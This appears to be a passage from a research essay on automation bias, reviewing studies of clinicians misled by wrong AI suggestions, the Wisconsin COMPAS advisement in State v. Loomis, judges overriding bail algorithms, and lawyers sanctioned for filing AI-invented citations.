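Other researchers have compared wrong advice with no advice, which shows more directly how many mistakes the AI causes. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) did this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays. Radiologists working alone had a false negative rate of 2.7%. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, the rate rose to between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on the experimental condition. Their false positive rate rose from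 51.4% without AI to more than 80% when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality.

Wrong AI suggestions usually mislead less experienced clinicians more than experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

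Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similar divide among 20 residents (doctors training as radiologists). The residents read 15 fictional breast cases written by a language model and chose a BI-RADS category and a plan for each, such as a biopsy or a routine check a year later. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which was right for half the residents and badly wrong for the others. Early-stage residents chose the right plan in 77.3% of cases with a right estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. Where the patient had cancer, the figures were 92% and 48%. The advanced residents' overall score barely differed (90.7% and 89.3%).

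Early-stage residents also chose the right category less often after a wrong estimate, but this drop was smaller, from 57.3% to 38.7%. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues infer that trainees may describe a lesion correctly and still let the AI change their plan. The published totals don't establish that any one resident did both, but they do show that residents' plans didn't always match their categories. With a right estimate, early-stage residents chose the right plan in 92% of the cancer cases but the right category in only 44%, so in at least 48% of these cases they chose the right plan and the wrong category. They may have taken the plan from the AI's estimate. All the cases were written reports, so the study didn't test whether residents would have spotted the problem in an image.

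In the mammogram experiment, over half of even the very experienced radiologists' ratings were wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Such mistakes also happen with real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% gave unnecessary drugs as a result.

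Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

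Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since both groups saw the same advice on the other three cases, the drop on the cases with flawed advice was probably about twice as large. But every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

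Using AI may also weaken the skill experts need to catch its mistakes. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. Differences in the patients or the season could explain some of this fall, and nobody knows whether it lasted.

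### Telling clinicians how good the system is

There is little direct evidence on whether doctors catch more of an AI's mistakes when they know its error rate. Few clinical experiments seem to have told some doctors the error rate and withheld it from others.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) told physicians that the AI's sensitivity and specificity were "on par with experts in the field". Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound staff, cites this experiment as evidence that clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. The experiment does not support that claim, which would count heavily against disclosure if it were true.

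In the experiment, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine each diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays. Each case came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right for six patients and wrong for two. Some participants believed that the suggestions came from an AI, and the rest believed that they came from an experienced radiologist with an equally good record. This made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they relied on it just as much. About 28% of radiologists accepted both wrong diagnoses and another 28% rejected both. Among the other physicians, 42% accepted both and 17% rejected both. Everyone in the AI group heard the same favourable description of the AI, so the experiment can't show how a less favourable one would have affected them.

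Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested a warning more directly in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*. They asked 92 radiologists to rate both breasts in 15 mammogram examinations with 30 AI suggestions, 8 of which were wrong. In one part of the study, some radiologists first watched a video in which experts explained the pitfalls and limitations of medical AI. Others saw a video about its benefits, a video about both, or no video. Radiologists in all four groups tended to follow the suggestions, whether right or wrong.

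This result is stronger evidence against general warnings than against disclosing error rates. The video described AI in medicine but did not give the tool's own error rate or identify the mammograms it tended to get wrong. The study was also a pilot with only about 13 radiologists in each of its seven groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The registration for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a Lahore University of Management Sciences study, describes a randomised trial with 50 physicians that combines information about the language model's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Because physicians receive the two together, the trial can't isolate the effect of the accuracy figure.

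Warnings could also do harm, because doctors sometimes underuse good advice. Sánchez reviews a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% for those without, while GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why physicians gained so little from GPT-4. They may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impression. If they were dismissing right answers, a reminder that language models make mistakes might have led them to dismiss more.

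### Why wrong suggestions get through

A suggested diagnosis can shape how a doctor looks at the evidence. Psychologists call this anchoring, where people start from an answer they are given and don't move far enough away from it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that physicians who see a diagnosis first may search the X-ray for features that fit it. Wrong advice was especially harmful on two X-rays where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Readers often overlook these places, so the physicians depended most on the advice there.

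The same wrong advice did as much harm when attributed to a radiologist as when attributed to an AI, so anchoring doesn't seem to require special trust in machines. A doctor who has read that an AI errs 10% of the time, and believes that figure, may therefore still be anchored by its answer.

AI can also change where doctors look and for how long. In an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (2026), ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) reports that the AI missed the cancer in 14 of these cases. The median reader detected 71% of those cancers without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that, with AI, readers fixed their eyes on these images less often and for less time. They seem to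 have taken the lack of an AI suggestion as a reason to stop looking.

This change in attention can help when the AI marks the right places. In another eye-tracking study, AI support improved cancer detection by 12 breast-screening radiologists and drew more of their attention to suspicious areas (Radiological Society of North America, 2025).

An AI's mistakes may also become harder to catch as they become rarer. In the mammogram experiment, the AI's suggestion was wrong in about one in three cases. With the screening tool from the first section, only about one all-clear in 1,890 would be wrong. Radiologists may then stop looking for mistakes, much like doctors with alert fatigue, and honestly disclosing the low error rate could encourage them to stop.

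Few clinical experiments test this directly, because a realistic one would need thousands of scans for each mistake. Researchers instead fill their test sets with cancers and errors. Half the women in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) had cancer, compared with about six in 1,000 in ordinary screening. An inflated error rate exaggerates how many patients wrong advice would harm, but it may also make each mistake easier to catch, because participants soon notice that the system is fallible. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues limited the number of wrong suggestions so that radiologists would not lose trust in all the suggestions.

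### Reading first, explanations and confidence scores

The simplest remedy for anchoring is to have the doctor decide before seeing the AI's answer. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 223 dermatologists made 24 classifications this way and could then revise them. Their accuracy fell by 7% when the advice was wrong and rose by 3% when it was right. Because the advice was usually right, their overall accuracy rose slightly, from 63% to 65%.

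Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used the same order with 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, who looked for fractures and other problems in X-rays of the arm and hand. The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations. After participants saw its advice, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong. Where it was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3. Many participants viewed the X-rays on a phone, and only about half their answers were right even before the advice, so the study was not much like hospital work.

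These losses are much smaller than those in the mammogram experiment, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the gap to the order of reading. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite older research that does compare the two orders, using computer-aided detection, an earlier kind of software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. The software was more likely to impair radiologists' performance when they saw its marks from the start than when they used them as a second look, but seeing the marks immediately saved time.

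Letting doctors choose when to see the advice is a weaker safeguard. Wrong advice misled both the radiologists in the video study, who had to press a button to reveal each suggestion, and the physicians in Pakistan, who could ignore ChatGPT altogether.

Explanations have a mixed record. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave some radiologists a heatmap (a coloured overlay that highlights the areas behind the AI's suggestion) and others a heatmap and a list of features of the case. Neither did much to stop them following wrong suggestions. A senior radiologist had drawn these heatmaps by hand, but the radiographers in a study by Rainey and colleagues saw AI-generated ones and did no better. On X-rays that showed an injury or disease, their average accuracy fell from about 66% to 58% after they saw the heatmap, then rose to 72% when they saw the AI's diagnosis. In *Quantifying the impact of AI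 recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, explanations did not significantly change how closely doctors followed an AI's prescribing advice.

Explanations in words may work better than heatmaps. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that radiologists were 12.2 percentage points more accurate with a language model that explained its reasoning step by step than with no model, and 7.2 points more accurate than with a model that gave only its diagnosis. A radiologist can check each step of the reasoning against the findings and see where it goes wrong. A heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the AI's output, but not how the AI interpreted them.

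Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight pathologists examine 115 throat biopsies, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. The AI labelled each of its diagnoses as high or low confidence. It missed invasive cancer on several slides, and on six of these at least one pathologist using the AI also missed the cancer. The AI had labelled all six diagnoses as low confidence.

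The label correctly indicated a need for caution, but the less experienced pathologists did not act on it. They accepted the AI's diagnoses of healthy tissue or a mild abnormality on slides that showed cancer. Two specialists also missed cancers that the AI had missed, but they diagnosed a severe abnormality, which is a less dangerous mistake. All the pathologists had received a tutorial and a written guide to the system. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues propose a pop-up alert for low-confidence diagnoses, but doctors who override most of their prescribing alerts might soon dismiss these too.

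A high confidence score can also mislead. On one X-ray in the radiography study, the AI gave a wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence. A supplier that shows confidence scores therefore also needs to tell doctors how often the AI is wrong at each level of confidence.

### How screening with AI can still do well

Although wrong advice misleads radiologists in these experiments, AI has done well in large-scale screening. The main evidence is MASAI, the Swedish trial mentioned in the first section, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammogram reading with AI support or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Sánchez reviews its three published analyses. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity stayed at 98.5%. Doctors diagnosed slightly fewer cancers between screening rounds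 in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women versus 1.76), which suggests that AI did not cause radiologists to miss more cancers overall. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

Such a result can occur even when radiologists check an AI's output poorly. The screening tool from the first section flags 450 of 500 cancers and misses 50. Suppose radiologists working alone would find 71% of both kinds, or 355 in all. Suppose also that with the tool they find only 39% of the ones it missed, as in the eye-tracking study. They then overlook 16 cancers that they would have caught alone. To make up for this, the tool's alarms only have to raise their detection rate among the 450 flagged cancers from 71% to 75%. If the alarms raise it to 80%, the radiologists find about 380 cancers, 25 more than they would have found alone, even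 though they catch little more than half as many of the tool's misses.

The pathologists' results followed this pattern. Together, the eight examined 312 slides of invasive cancer in each round and missed about 54 without AI and 35 with it. But in at least five of those 35 cases, a pathologist had made the right diagnosis without AI. Likewise, in *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI led trainee doctors to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. AI may help inexperienced doctors the most, and also mislead them the most. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, AI raised the sensitivity of senior trainees from 55.4% to 64.1% but made no significant difference to consultants.

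MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. It had no group whose mammograms were read by AI alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's own decisions, which effective oversight requires. Using AI also cut the number of readings by radiologists by 44%, from two per mammogram to an average of about 1.1, so most women in the AI group must have had only one radiologist look at their images.

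A better AI can make patients safer even if doctors become worse at checking it. If radiologists catch 39% of the screening tool's 50 misses, about 30 cancers go undetected. If an improved version missed only 10 cancers and radiologists caught none of them, 10 would go undetected. A hospital that cares mainly about outcomes might therefore achieve more by changing the tool than by telling radiologists its error rates. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that the AI's missed cancers impaired readers' performance the most, and recommends taking this into account when setting the AI's alarm threshold. A lower threshold would leave fewer cancers unmarked but raise more false alarms.

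A better average doesn't help a patient whose cancer both the AI and the radiologist missed, and the radiologist is still answerable for the report. Elnaeem notes that no current framework transfers any of that responsibility to software. Sánchez cites an opinion article by Sokol (2026), who reports that the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sokol advises doctors to make sure they can justify accepting an AI's recommendation by more than the fact that the AI made it. To justify accepting an all-clear, the radiologist would have to say that she examined the scan herself and saw nothing. She could say this honestly even if, like the readers in the eye-tracking study, she had looked less carefully because the AI had marked nothing.

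## The warnings Wisconsin judges must receive with risk scores

Many American judges receive risk scores, which predict whether a person will commit another crime. Software or a points system calculates the scores from the person's age, criminal record and other facts. A judge who doubts a score cannot check it as directly as a radiologist can check an AI's suggestion by looking at the scan again, because the predicted crime has not happened. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a judge who receives one widely used score at sentencing must also receive a list of warnings about it.

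### Eric Loomis's score

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the rest but agreed with him that the judge could consider them at sentencing. A corrections officer then prepared a presentence report, the background file a judge reads before choosing a sentence, and attached Loomis's COMPAS scores.

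COMPAS is a commercial program from a company then called Northpointe. It uses an offender's criminal file and an interview to rate the person's risk of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending, each from one to ten. The company treats the formula as a trade secret. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that risk scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether an offender goes to prison.

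The trial judge, Scott Horne, had this warning but still cited the score. He told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and refused probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that using COMPAS had denied him due process because he could not check the accuracy of a score with a secret formula, the score described a group of similar offenders although he was entitled to an individual sentence, and it took his gender into account. The supreme court rejected all three arguments. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley reasoned that Loomis could check the answers that went into the score, that judges remained free to disagree with it, and that accounting for gender made it more accurate. Judges may therefore consider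 a COMPAS score, but they may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They also may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

### Five cautions and no error rate

Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must now carry a written advisement that lists these limits. It should also contain five cautions:

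- Northpointe's trade secrecy has prevented disclosure of how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
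- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

None of the cautions includes an error rate. From the advisement alone, a judge can't learn what share of people with high scores reoffend (the positive predictive value) or what share of people who would not reoffend get a high score (the false positive rate, or one minus the specificity).

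The court knew of research that could have made the cautions more specific. Bradley's opinion cites a New York study that found "satisfactory predictive accuracy". It also cites a 2010 California study in which the scale for general reoffending met the conventional standard but the scale for violence did not, and an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate for white defendants. Northpointe disputes that analysis.

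Other researchers have since reported some of the missing figures. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, put the accuracy of COMPAS at slightly more than 65%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2024), in *Code is law*, found that COMPAS predictions favour jailing over release. A judge who knew this would at least have a reason to doubt high scores more than low ones.

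The court had no Wisconsin error rate to disclose, and one from Florida or California might have misled judges because reoffending rates differ from place to place.

### Whether judges can use the cautions

Bradley expected the cautions to help judges "better assess the accuracy" of a score and decide how much weight to give it. The alternative to risk scores was often intuition, and the court had earlier urged judges to seek more complete information before sentencing. Wisconsin's corrections department already expected its staff to disagree with the tool's risk rating in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tool does not capture, and the court expected judges to exercise similar discretion. It also wanted the advisement updated as research progressed. For example, the caution that no Wisconsin validation study existed could be replaced if one were completed.

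A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, also titled *State v. Loomis*, argues that the advisement is unlikely to produce informed scepticism. Judges read that studies have "raised questions" about race but don't learn which studies or how serious the problem is, so they can't tell how far to discount a score. They might discount it too little, or so much that they overlook low-risk offenders who could safely avoid prison. Judges also face pressure to trust the scores. Professional bodies endorse risk assessment, some states require it, and a high score can anchor a judge's thinking even when the judge knows its weaknesses.

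Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, gave some evidence for this objection. At oral argument, the justices repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also refused to let Northpointe file a brief, which Abrahamson called a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get". If a supreme court could not understand the tool after full argument, a trial judge is unlikely to understand it from five short cautions. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would at least show whether they had understood the warning.

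The corrections department's 10% is a prediction of how often staff will disagree with the tool, so it doesn't supply the missing error rate. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, told ProPublica that, other things being equal, a high score will still make the minimum sentence much less likely.

Disclosure helped the state defend the sentence. The supreme court treated the warning in Loomis's presentence report as proof that Horne knew the score's limits, although Horne had cited the score when refusing probation. Horne had not seen the five new cautions, but that made no difference because he said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The doctor's testimony in *Ackermann* had a similar effect. A future defendant may find it just as hard to win an appeal if the judge has received the advisement, lists other reasons for the sentence and says the score only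 confirmed them.

### A test of the advisement

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested whether the Wisconsin warnings change decisions. The researchers asked 878 Americans with jury experience but no legal training about fifty past cases. The researchers knew whether each defendant had reoffended in the following two years. Participants estimated the risk of reoffending, stated their confidence and decided whether to grant bail. In the main version, they first decided without the machine's prediction.

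The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. A bail decision depends on whether the risk is above a cut-off, so someone who lowers an estimate from 70% to 60% may still think the risk too high for release. Participants also became no better at identifying which defendants had reoffended.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača then rewrote the warnings in plain language and added information about the low accuracy of the machine's predictions, but the results were essentially the same. Bail decisions also stayed the same when participants saw the prediction from the start. Including more defendants who had committed violent crimes made no difference either.

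These results support the *Harvard Law Review* comment's prediction that the advisement would not work. They also cast doubt on one obvious way to improve it, which is to add an accuracy figure. That should help if judges' main difficulty is that they don't know how strong the criticisms are, but it did not help these participants. This is consistent with most of the laboratory tests described earlier.

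Stronger measures changed decisions for the worse. When Engel and Grgić-Hlača paid participants for correct answers, gave them feedback and added striking graphical warnings, participants followed the machine's advice less often, and they rejected it more often when it was closer to the truth.

None of the participants was a judge, and nobody went to jail because of their answers. They made bail decisions, whereas the *Loomis* advisement applies to sentencing. Judges might use the warnings better because they handle many such cases and must give reasons, or they might pay less attention to them after reading the same text in hundreds of files.

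### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Court records show that judges often depart from risk scores, and that many do so badly. A warning that made judges more sceptical might be what they needed if they simply accepted the scores.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. An algorithm rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

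Judges who jail more people will usually see less crime among those they release, so simply comparing reoffending rates would make harsher judges look better. Angelova and colleagues instead compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83% of defendants, for instance, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 83% with the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers estimated this from patterns across judges with different release rates. They could do so because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

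On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. Most judges therefore did not meet the first section's condition for useful overrides.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper to those in their colleagues' overrides, but they seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when deciding on cash bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses. After hearing a case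 in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges became more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants. The two groups were similar in age, politics and years on the bench, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Two of the Wisconsin cautions would not have applied in this city. The jurisdiction had tested the algorithm on its own defendants, and the judges were trained in the scoring system and had a full list of its factors, yet most still overrode the algorithm badly. Angelova and colleagues did not test what would happen if judges knew the algorithm's error rate, but a warning that merely led all of them to override it more would probably have increased misconduct by defendants, since only one judge in ten made overrides that helped.

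A judge also needs to know how often her own overrides are right, and experience is a poor guide. She may well hear about it if she releases someone against the algorithm's advice and that person commits a crime, but she never finds out if someone she jailed would have caused no trouble. A court could try to improve oversight by giving each judge estimates of her own results, although Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to show how well any one judge performed.

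### Overrides that helped, and overrides with other aims

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that gives a more favourable picture of human judgment. Court staff gave the judge a risk assessment if the case number was even and withheld it if the number was odd. The assessment came from the Public Safety Assessment, a points system based on age and criminal history, and included a recommendation for or against cash bail. In the 1,891 cases analysed, providing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

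Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used data from the same trial to compare the judge with the algorithm. The judge's decision differed from the algorithm's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge did not see it, and still differed in 24% when the judge did. In about 70% of the disagreements, the recommendation was harsher than the decision. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but following it every time would have made them worse. The judge would then have imposed cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble if released.

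The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in leniency before comparing judges with the algorithm, while the Dane County comparison did not. In Dane County, the algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in about 25%. The judge may therefore have done better by being more lenient, without being any better at ranking defendants by risk. The comparison also treated wrongly imposing cash bail and wrongly releasing a defendant as equally bad mistakes. Only about 6% of arrestees in the trial committed a new violent crime, so by this count even a judge who released everyone would have made few mistakes about violence. Imai and colleagues note that the recommendations look too severe unless a new crime is harmful enough to justify them.

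A judge may also override a perfectly accurate score at sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia courts that used risk scores to recommend alternatives to prison and jail for low-risk, nonviolent offenders. The scores influenced judges. Offenders who barely qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of the offenders who received the recommendation avoided being locked up, and the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

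Part of the reason was that judges were lenient with young offenders, who tend to have high risk scores. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less to blame. If such an override frees a likely reoffender, a study of prediction may count it as a mistake, even though the judge may have understood the risk. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had less excuse, since the law there allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial.

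Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that there is little evidence about when overriding the scores improves those decisions.

### How scores protect judges from blame

Judges also have their own reasons to follow or reject a score. In interviews with Stevenson and Doleac, many said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low score gives the judge a second opinion to point to if someone they release reoffends. Stevenson and Doleac suggest this as one explanation for why sentences for sex offenders in Virginia became shorter on average after the state introduced a risk assessment, even though the assessment authorised only longer ones.

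In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found a similar pattern in bail decisions. Recommendations of leniency made judges 30% to 40% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases, which fits the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge could face for a decision. If so, a warning that a score is unreliable could make a low score less protection against those consequences. Some judges might then choose prison for low-risk offenders, even if the warning had not changed their view of the risk.

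## Lawyers who file citations invented by AI

Unlike a judge with a risk score, a lawyer who doubts a citation can find out within minutes from a legal database whether the case exists. Lawyers have also had years of warnings that AI invents cases, so a warning should be more likely to work here than almost anywhere else.

A language model asked for a supporting case can produce a convincing name, court, date and quotation for a decision no court made. These inventions are called hallucinations. The first high-profile example in the US federal courts was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). The brief in *Mata* cited seven nonexistent cases, one of which listed a real judge on the panel, according to the federal Fifth Circuit's ruling in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026). The *Mata* court imposed a $5,000 penalty and found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith, according to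 the legal data company Vaquill (2026). The software developer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes, but two years later, in a post about *AI Hallucination Cases*, he called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025).

### What the lawyers in Johnson v. Dunn knew

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama dealt with lawyers who had received unusually clear warnings. The law firm Butler Snow was defending the former head of Alabama's prisons against a lawsuit by Frankie Johnson, a prisoner. In May 2025 the firm's lawyers filed two motions containing five false citations from ChatGPT. Matthew Reeves, a partner, had used ChatGPT to find support for two routine points and had not looked up any of the cases.

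Two years earlier, Butler Snow had emailed all its lawyers that AI output "can appear perfectly researched and logical while in fact it is wholly inaccurate". The firm required them to get written permission to use AI for research and to check the results fully by traditional methods. Reeves admitted that he knew about the firm's limits on AI and had not followed them.

Nobody else checked the citations either. William Cranford, who drafted and filed both motions, read Reeves's additions only for grammar and typing errors. William Lunsford, who led the group, did not read the first motion. He scanned the second and approved it within about fifteen minutes without studying the legal authorities. Neither knew that Reeves had used AI. Johnson's side noticed the false citations.

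Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded the three men, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to send her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every case they were handling. She released the firm without a sanction.

The firm's warnings did not stop Reeves, but they affected who took the blame. The usual federal rule on sanctions does not cover motions of this kind, so Manasco had to find conduct equivalent to bad faith. She based that finding against Reeves partly on the warnings he had ignored, which also helped show that the firm had acted reasonably. A supplier that discloses its tool's error rate to a doctor might hope for a similar result.

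The warnings may still have prevented other mistakes. An outside law firm reviewed more than 2,400 citations in 330 court filings by the lawyers involved and found no other invented cases, but the review can't show whether the warnings were the reason. All five lawyers swore that they had never otherwise used a public chatbot to generate citations for a court.

### From general warnings to measured rates

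Most warnings to lawyers about AI errors don't include how often they occur. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, its 2024 ethics guidance on generative AI (GAI), says that how much a lawyer should check "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". The opinion gives no number, as Vaquill notes.

Some vendors were telling lawyers that their research tools had solved the problem through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and then bases its answer on what it finds. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) quotes Casetext as claiming that such methods were "eliminating" hallucinations and LexisNexis as promising "hallucination-free" legal citations.

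The Stanford researchers tested these claims by asking the tools more than 200 legal questions. They registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than the general-purpose model GPT-4.

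Even at the lower rate of 17%, a lawyer who relied on ten answers in one brief would have about an 84% chance of getting at least one that contained a hallucination, if the errors were independent. But these rates describe products from 2024, and AI has improved greatly since then. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave 17% to 33% as the rate for such systems, which could badly mislead a lawyer who took it as a measurement of a current product.

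An AI's exact error rate matters less to a lawyer checking whether cases exist than to a radiologist. The rarer a system's errors, the more accurately its reviewer must distinguish them from correct output. A lawyer can easily do this by looking up every citation, because a search finds real cases but not invented ones. The search takes minutes and a false citation can get a lawyer removed from a case, so checking every citation is worthwhile whether the tool invents one in three or one in a hundred.

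Some courts have therefore considered requiring lawyers to confirm that they have checked their filings. The Fifth Circuit proposed a rule under which anyone who used AI would certify that a human had reviewed the text for accuracy. In many of the thirteen public comments, people argued that existing rules already required accurate filings, and the court posted a reminder on its website instead of adopting the rule. Florida has since amended its rules to require that filings include verification that the cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. A certificate at least requires the lawyer to do something about a particular document, though a lawyer who signs a brief without checking it could also sign the certificate without checking.

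### Why the number of cases cannot measure the warnings

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known list of court decisions about invented material. It contained 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

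Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries on Charlotin's list in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Not all of these lawyers were punished, since the list also includes warnings and orders to explain.

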